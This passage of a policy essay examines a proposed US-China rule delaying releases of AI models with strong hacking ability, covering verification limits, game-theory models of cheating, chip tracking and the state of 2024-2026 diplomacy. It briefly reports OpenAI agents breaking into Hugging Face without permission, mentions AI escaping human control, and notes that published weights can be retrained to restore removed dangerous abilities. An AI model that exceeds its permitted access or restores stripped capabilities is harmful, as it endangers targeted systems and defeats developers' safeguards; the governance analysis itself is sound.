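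| Day | What happens | Hospitals still exposed | What the other government can see for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Testers find that the American model is over the threshold, and Washington tells Beijing | 1,000 | Nothing |
| 0 | Defenders get access, and the American company's wait begins | 1,000 | Patches, as they come out |
| 40 | The Chinese model crosses the threshold, Beijing tells Washington and the Chinese company's wait begins | 397 | Nothing |
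| 90 | The American company sells filtered access | 125 | The launch, and how well the filters work |
| 130 | The Chinese company sells filtered access | 50 | The same |
| 220 | The Chinese company publishes the weights | 6 | The whole model |

Without the rule, the Chinese company might have published the weights on day 40, with 397 hospitals exposed. The rule postpones each company's launch by 90 days, so the American company keeps its 40-day lead. If both waits ended on day 90 instead, the hospitals would be about as safe, but the two companies would launch on the same day.

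Each government has to trust the test results the other reports until the model is released. A company could lie about its score and launch without waiting. If it published the weights, foreign testers could measure the model's ability and expose the lie within days or weeks. A model released behind filters is harder to check, because outside tests mostly measure how good the filters are. Anthropic also bars users in China, so the rule would have to give Chinese testers an account.

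### What the main proposals would bind

The China Books Review's proposal is the closest to this rule, although it doesn't say how long the wait would be or who would run the tests. MacCarthy's certificate would instead keep a model off the market until it passed the tests. A model that passed on its first day could go on sale immediately, even if hospitals were still repairing flaws that a less careful company's model could exploit. A rule could require both a certificate and a wait.

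An article in the South China Morning Post proposes a conditional treaty on development. It would take effect only when models came close to threatening the whole world, for example by helping terrorists build bioweapons or by escaping human control. The treaty would then forbid companies to develop unsafe models. A global network of AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would decide which models were safe, and governments would enforce those decisions by controlling access to computing power. The condition is meant to help governments that disagree about when the danger will arrive, since they would give up nothing until it did. They would still have to agree on how to recognise the danger.

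Other authors don't want a bargain. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which MacCarthy and Schonander also favour. He suggests sharing a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. Regular talks would also show each side how well the other understands a danger. Leaders without any information will assume the worst, so the talks would help even though they can't prove what the other side will do.

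Sheehan opposes trading safety measures for concessions such as looser chip controls, because making AI safe takes sustained effort and a government that acts only to please another will do it badly. This is a good objection to bargaining over how companies test and train their models, but a much weaker one to a waiting period, since even a reluctant company can keep to a launch date. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the talks might cover release restrictions once the two sides have built some trust.

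In September the Center for American Progress proposed five steps for the two governments:

1. Set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. Define a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing.
3. Start a working group on pacing and announce the date of its next meeting.
4. Declare that research on keeping AI under human control should be public.
5. Have the two presidents issue a joint statement.

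None of these steps would delay a release, though an agreed definition of a security threat could later become a capability threshold. The think tank argues that America might gain from the fourth step, publishing safety research, even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the American research to make their own models safer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence would cause human extinction, wants much more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that could last for decades, with the United States and China leading a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. They estimate that DeepSeek's r1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times that. The coalition would approve and monitor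 runs between 10^22 and 10^24, track AI chips from the factory and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

| Proposal | What it binds | What sets it off | Would it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Books Review | Release | A model that passes the state of the art by a set margin | Yes, for a period still to be set |
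| MacCarthy | Release | Any model that a company wants to release | Until the model passes |
| South China Morning Post | Development | A model that comes close to threatening the world | Only by preventing the model |
| Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander | Nothing | Nothing | Only if a country chooses to |
| Center for American Progress | Nothing yet, though the talks would be about pacing | An agreed security threat | No |
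| Scher and colleagues | Training and research | A training run above 10^24 operations | Only by preventing the model |

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their plan doesn't exist. The plan also addresses a different danger. A halt on training might prevent superintelligence, but people could keep using existing models, including any already good at hacking.

### What each side could see without inspectors

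Outsiders can easily see public launches and published weights, but secret sales and internal deployment are harder to detect. Private use by a government is the hardest to detect, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of 35 H100 chips, though running it would take a little more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that 100 of these chips fit in a 12-metre container.

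Inspectors might not recognise a violation even if they found the container. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that an inspector could tell apart. An inspector can see whether a missile silo is empty, but can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to write a tax return or an exploit.

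Employees are a more promising source of evidence. Suppose 50 employees know that their company is secretly selling a withheld model, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it during the wait. The chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If only five people know, that chance falls to 10%. A company with many secret customers would therefore run a serious risk of exposure, while a small team working for an intelligence agency would probably avoid it. The risk would also be lower in a country that punishes people who report to foreigners.

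### Why inspection may reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so seldom agree to the inspections that could reassure their rivals. In their model, one state could secretly build a new weapon and the other watches for it. Each attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and everyone finds out when it does. If it fails, the watcher still detects it with probability *τ*. A state that cheats loses the benefits of the agreement, *S*, once the other side finds out, and gains *G* if it gets the weapon. If we leave out the cost of trying, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

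[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG*

With invented values of *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 4 and *G* = 10, the watcher must detect at least 37.5% of failed attempts. If the weapon is worth 14 instead of 10, the watcher must detect at least 62.5%.

Inspections could raise the detection rate, but the inspecting state might also learn how to attack the state it inspects. Suppose the inspecting state needs to detect 60% of cheating attempts to feel safe, but inspections good enough to detect more than 50% would reveal so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. No level of inspection would then satisfy both states. If inspections revealed only cheating, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon was.

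In one of Coe and Vaynman's examples, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman call this kind of agreement a closed deal, one that each side can check without the other's cooperation. They selected the cases in which they looked for the problem seen in Iraq, so their evidence shows that it can wreck agreements but is less informative about how often it does.

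Inspecting AI data centres would create serious security risks. An inspector looking for secret use of a withheld model might learn how many advanced chips a Chinese company has obtained, how it trains its models and which government offices it serves. American companies would worry just as much about Chinese inspectors stealing their model weights. A rule that covered only public launches and open-weight releases would avoid most of these risks, because each country could check compliance without entering the other's data centres.

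### What hardware-based checks can do so far

Checking a rule on internal deployment or pacing would require some way to see what chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods. One uses security features inside the chips to record what the chips have been used for. Two use separate devices, one to read the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use and compare them with what the company says it ran. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying.

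In theory, any one of the six layers could catch a violation on its own, so a cheat would have to evade all of them. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until engineers solve several hard problems, such as keeping a supplier from building a hidden weakness into the chips. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a government running one model on a few dozen chips could probably evade the technical layers.

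Scher and Thiergart (2025) are somewhat more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given political will and some help from the monitored countries. These views are compatible if inspectors and informants do most of the early work.

Monitoring a data centre requires knowing where it is, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that smaller data centres are much harder to locate.

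| Size, in H100 chips or their equivalent | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container |

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A state that tried might be able to hide a data centre with 10,000 chips or even 100,000. Sales records help, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of the others but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

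Better algorithms make a release rule harder to check every year. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need about 1,100 in two years, and satellites might not detect the building that housed them.

Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what should happen after a violation. These are political questions that better chips won't resolve.

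### How quickly a breach must come to light

Hidden breaches are most dangerous when they last a long time. The earlier games left out how long a breach lasts because each country chose only once. Suppose instead the two countries face the same choice every three months, each time with a new model. Each waits until it discovers that the other has cheated, and after that it always releases.

A country gets *R* in each period when both wait, *P* when both release and *T* when it releases alone. It values the next period's payoff at *δ* times this period's, so always waiting is worth:

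*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*)

If a country cheats and the other takes *n* periods to notice, the cheat gets *T* in each of those periods and *P* in every later one, which is worth:

[*T*(1 − *δ*^*n*) + *δ*^*n* *P*]/(1 − *δ*)

Waiting is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T* − *δ*^*n*(*T* − *P*), which rearranges to:

*δ*^*n* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, *T* = 4, *R* = 3 and *P* = 2, so *δ*^*n* must be at least one half. The table also shows a smaller breach, such as selling a withheld model to a few secret customers, where I assume the cheat's payoff is 3.2 instead of 4.

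| Periods before the other side notices | Lowest *δ* that sustains waiting, full release (*T* = 4) | Lowest *δ* that sustains waiting, small breach (*T* = 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

At *δ* = 0.8, the agreement holds if a full release is discovered within nine months, or a small breach within two years. This is encouraging for a release rule, because a full release is obvious on the first day and the breaches that take longest to find usually bring less benefit. Secret military use could be an exception, since it might be both well hidden and very valuable.

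*δ* depends on how long officials expect the agreement to last as well as on how patient they are. Suppose they value the next quarter at 98% of this one but see a 15% chance each quarter that a crisis will end the agreement. Then *δ* is 0.98 × 0.85, or about 0.83, and a full release could go unnoticed for up to three quarters without making cheating worthwhile. If they put the chance of a crisis at 40%, *δ* falls to about 0.59, and the other side would have to notice the release within one quarter to deter cheating.

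Releasing everything forever is also a harsh response to what might be a mistake. If each quarter had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agreement would last only five years on average. The countries could instead release freely for two periods after a breach and then start waiting again. With detection in one period, that would deter cheating if *δ* + *δ*² ≥ 1, which requires a *δ* of at least 0.62, compared with 0.5 under permanent release.

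The formula assumes that every round is alike and that there will always be another, so it works poorly for a release that permanently changes the situation, such as the publication of weights that let anyone make a dangerous virus. For such a breach, the rule has to rely on prevention, with each government checking its own companies before they publish.

### Third countries and small developers

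A two-country rule works only while nobody else can build an equally dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped development, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. If that estimate is right, a newcomer is fairly unlikely to catch up during a 90-day wait today, but a lead of a couple of years wouldn't be enough for a halt lasting decades.

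Tencent and Moonshot cut the hacking abilities of their latest models, but anyone who has a model's weights can train it further and may be able to restore what the developer removed. Before developers publish any weights, the rule should therefore make them test how easily someone could restore a dangerous ability. Even without the weights, a small company could distil a hosted model by training its own model on the hosted model's answers.

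A threshold based on computing power would catch fewer small developers each year. China's draft export rules use 10^26 operations as one of their criteria. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25, which is below that threshold. A threshold based on ability would avoid this problem, but testing every small company's models would be expensive. Governments could start with a short, cheap test of hacking ability and run the full test only on models that scored well.

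Washington and Beijing would have considerable power over developers in other countries. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. MacCarthy's rule for hosting sites could apply to a French model as easily as to a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and allow countries to escalate if those failed. That response seems far out of proportion to launching a model three months early.

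Other countries would have reason to resent rules that the United States and China wrote for them. Cohere's co-founder has already objected to a few American companies writing the rules, and a small Canadian developer might see a joint threshold as a way for larger developers to protect themselves. Early access for defenders in other countries would give those governments something in return, since their hospitals run the same software.

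If a developer in a third country released an equally dangerous model, waiting would protect few people, so the rule should let American and Chinese companies release theirs too. A company might try to trigger that exception by releasing its model through a foreign subsidiary or passing the weights to a friendly developer abroad. To prevent this, the rule should apply to any model that an American or Chinese company trained, wherever it is released.

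## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

As of 4 December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have no joint rule on releases, and neither government has promised the other that it will delay, restrict or withhold any model. For some of the reported agreements, the only evidence is one side's account. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

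### The first talks, in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, and another official led the American side. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The delegations had come to discuss different subjects, and neither could offer much on the subject the other cared about. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

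Biden and Xi made more progress that November in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published accounts of the meeting that include this, so there is no doubt they agreed on it. But the agreement concerns military uses of AI and does not affect what companies may sell.

### How the dialogue began

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the last day China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave reporters a long account of the results, which his ministry published as *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He said the two countries would have more exchanges on subjects including military relations, trade, public health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement, but he didn't mention AI. Four days later a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents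 had agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had already said so.

Officials took another four months to hold the first session, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it the two countries' first AI dialogue, which overlooks the earlier meeting in Geneva. During those four months, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. At this pace, diplomats can't negotiate over one model at a time, so they would have to agree on a general rule that applies automatically to future models.

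On the day of the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Late the next day, the White House published a list of results. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November. Trump uses "super intelligence", a term that usually means machines that far exceed human ability, for AI of every kind, so the dialogue isn't limited to such machines.

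Both governments have confirmed the AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's account of the talks was more general. In it, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

### What the incident channel would do

The White House didn't explain which incidents the two governments would report or what they would have to tell each other. Paul Triolo, the industry analyst, told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, he said, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

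Experts differ on which incidents the two governments would have to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July but caused no harm on that scale, so Washington would probably have had to report the attack under Triolo's test but not under Chan's.

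The channel could be useful for accidents inside companies, which a rule on releases would not cover. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A government has good reason to explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack, but little reason to report an attack it ordered. To explain an accident, officials would still have to disclose what their companies' unreleased models can do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

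In either case, officials would normally use the channel only after something had gone wrong. It wouldn't require a company to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods

On 10 November, nine days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to next exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reports. Of the plans the two governments have announced, this comes closest to a rule on releases.

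Testing a model before release doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. A company could follow the best American practice, find that its model can take over a corporate network, and still put it on sale immediately. The plan covers testing methods, not scores, so neither government would learn how dangerous the other's models are. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which relays CNBC's report of the speech, the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

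Shared methods would still help if the two governments later wanted a capability threshold. Bessent said he expected the exchange, but there is so far no public sign that officials carried it out in Shenzhen.

### Whether the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish AI safety measures. If that were true, it would be the year's most important result for anyone who wants a joint rule.

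The report goes further than Trump did. By his account, he and Xi shared an opinion but didn't establish anything. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* gives his remarks to the American network NBC, as carried by Reuters. He said that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he answered that they hadn't gone into definitions.

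Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi planned to work together on reasonable rules for AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Back at the White House on 20 November, he said that they had agreed to draw up safety rules jointly, according to the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. That would go further than what he told NBC, but he did not say what the rules would cover or give a date.

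Chinese officials have not confirmed any of this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. China's embassy in Washington used almost the same words and added that the two sides should communicate and coordinate more. Neither text mentions guardrails or joint rules. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also adopted a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but its four points cover topics such as strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

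### Humans in military decisions

Bessent announced a separate result on 20 November, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This would cover much more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Xi had already said in Washington in September that the development of AI must always stay under human control, so the Chinese text from Shenzhen contains no obvious new commitment.

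It is also unclear what would count as taking part. A commander might have to approve each strike, or might approve only the whole operation and let software choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because an outsider watching a drone strike can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

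The table lists the AI agreements and reported agreements since 2024, apart from the Geneva meeting.

| Subject | Who has confirmed it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Both governments | Any way to check |
| AI dialogue, May 2026 | Both governments | An agreed agenda that the public can read |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | The incidents that would trigger a report |
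| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Bessent, as a plan | Evidence that it has happened |
| Minimal guardrails or joint rules, November 2026 | Trump | Any content, and Chinese confirmation |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, with a vaguer Chinese statement | Definitions, and any way to check |

None of these statements or agreements restricts the release of models. An American or Chinese company could publish the weights of a dangerous model the day it finished training without breaking any promise that either government has made to the other.

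### The American position

Bessent argues that the United States can't pause because China won't. This is a reason to reject unilateral restraint, and a fairly good one if the pause is long, but it doesn't count against reciprocal restraint because it implies that the United States could pause if China did too. There is no public sign that American officials have asked Beijing whether it would join a pause.

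He also told CNBC in November that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Like Amodei's military argument, this applies much more to slowing development than to delaying release.

Trump's view has been less consistent. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In Shenzhen he told leaders that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he then said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not allow anything that could control or restrain the technology. On NBC the same day, he praised guardrails.

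These statements are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but would accept a few that he had negotiated with Xi himself. He might then accept a 90-day delay agreed with Xi, but that would restrain the technology, which he had just promised not to allow. His record is also inconclusive, because his administration made OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 for 12 days in the summer.

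The contradiction matters for assurance because, in the stag hunt described earlier, Chinese officials should wait only if they think the United States is more likely than not to wait too. Trump's statements from 19 November could support almost any estimate of that likelihood.

### The Chinese position

Xi has said publicly that countries should develop AI together and keep it under human control. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him saying in his opening remarks in Washington that the United States and China had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. In September, Chinese leaders were more willing than Trump to call for safeguards.

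Beijing objects to some Americans connecting safety with keeping China behind. When reporters asked about Amodei's September essay, which makes that connection, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in *Global Times*, a state newspaper, that called the essay a veiled attempt to contain China and used the phrase "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry's reply was milder and did not use that phrase.

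The charge of containment has some basis, since Amodei says he wants to keep China behind. But wanting an advantage doesn't make his argument for slowing down wrong, and neither Guo's reply nor the *Global Times* criticism answers his point that AI could escape human control.

Chinese state television wanted Washington's rules to bind American companies and be open to outside audit. The review framework is still secret, so Beijing can say it is being asked to trust rules it can't read.

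Chinese leaders also present open models as a benefit to poorer countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Releasing models openly is hard to reconcile with human control, since nobody can recall published weights. China's draft export rules suggest that officials have noticed the problem, but they haven't offered to negotiate about it.

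Chinese scholars have been cautiously hopeful. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the May summit could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and whether later meetings would confirm and extend the progress. Another Fudan article (2026), published after the summit, called the long-term prospects "promising" and said the meeting had helped make AI a more practical subject in the two countries' strategic talks. By the first article's standard, the results so far are mostly procedural. The two countries added a channel to the dialogue in September, but officials have not yet shown that they have used it.

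### How chip controls affect the bargain

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy with a licence.

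China's foreign ministry called the measures a typical case of economic coercion. The day before Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, HeadTopics' copy of a CNN article in Japanese.

American officials treat chips and safety as separate subjects. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the contest for AI supremacy wouldn't affect it. He is probably right about that understanding, since an army can keep a person in charge of its weapons no matter how many chips it has.

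Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, explains why the separation looks odd from Beijing. She asks what cooperation on the safety of frontier models would look like if Washington wants China's help while denying it the computing power to build them. A Chinese official could suspect that a joint delay was another way to slow China down. That suspicion would be strongest about an agreement on pacing, which could preserve the American lead, but it would also make China harder to persuade of a short delay in releases.

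The controls may also push Chinese companies towards publishing their models' weights, the kind of release that is hardest to undo. A company needs a lot of chips to serve millions of customers from its own data centres, but if it publishes the weights, the customers supply the chips. By cutting off rented computing abroad, the November measures could make open weights more attractive to the companies that Washington most wants to adopt hosted access. Nobody has measured this effect, and companies such as Moonshot have other reasons to publish.

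Looser chip controls are an obvious thing for Washington to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint. The two countries have already made concessions of this kind for other purposes. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, writes that in the months around the May summit the United States eased controls on chips such as the H200, while China suspended some of its controls on rare earths, metals used in many high-tech products. American officials would therefore find it hard to claim that chip controls are never negotiable.

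But giving China chips in return for a 90-day delay would be a bad trade. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, even though it can get licences, because it is trying to build its own chips. If he is right, Beijing would want something better than the H200, and better chips would help Chinese companies develop more capable models for years. The United States would get a short delay in exchange for a lasting loss of its lead. Early access for Chinese defenders would be a smaller concession and would help protect the hospitals that the delay is meant to protect.

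Washington is also unlikely to make such an offer soon. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, are demanding tighter controls on technology because of spying allegations connected with Nvidia. Beijing calls the allegations groundless. China, too, can apply pressure, by restricting rare earths. One American think tank estimates that Chinese exports of them to the United States are still about 75% below their level before the restrictions.

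### What analysts think the two countries can manage

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, which makes any cooperation difficult. By contrast, some Chinese commentators say Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. If both countries expect their positions to improve, both have a reason to delay a binding agreement until they can get better terms.

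Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the two sides start by discussing how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home. His suggestion is close to the parallel approach that Sheehan and others favour.

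George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, expects the two governments to begin with easier subjects. He said that farm trade is simpler than AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

These are the opinions of a few experts, who were discussing AI cooperation in general. A short delay in releases would be a smaller commitment for each government than a halt in development, but a larger one than a hotline, because companies would lose sales. The November meeting fits the experts' expectations fairly well. The presidents talked about risk, and their governments published nothing that would bind a company.

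### Before the meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce ends on 10 January, which gives them other urgent business. Sky News Arabia reports a new dispute over Chinese regulations. American officials have warned companies that under these regulations they could lose assets in China if they comply with American sanctions or export controls. China's commerce ministry replied that the regulations aren't aimed at any one country, and accused Washington of double standards. A joint release rule would have to avoid this kind of conflict, or a company that withheld a model on one government's orders could face a penalty from the other.

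Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, tells American clients that the G20 is their last chance to get something from Beijing before conditions change, though his advice is about business in general. The clearest sign of progress on AI would be for both governments to publish a text defining the minimal guardrails Trump mentioned.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree on a "pact" of common AI standards at their next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. He would need the approval of both the United States and China, and Trump has just told leaders that he won't allow global rules, so Burnham is likely to begin with private talks.
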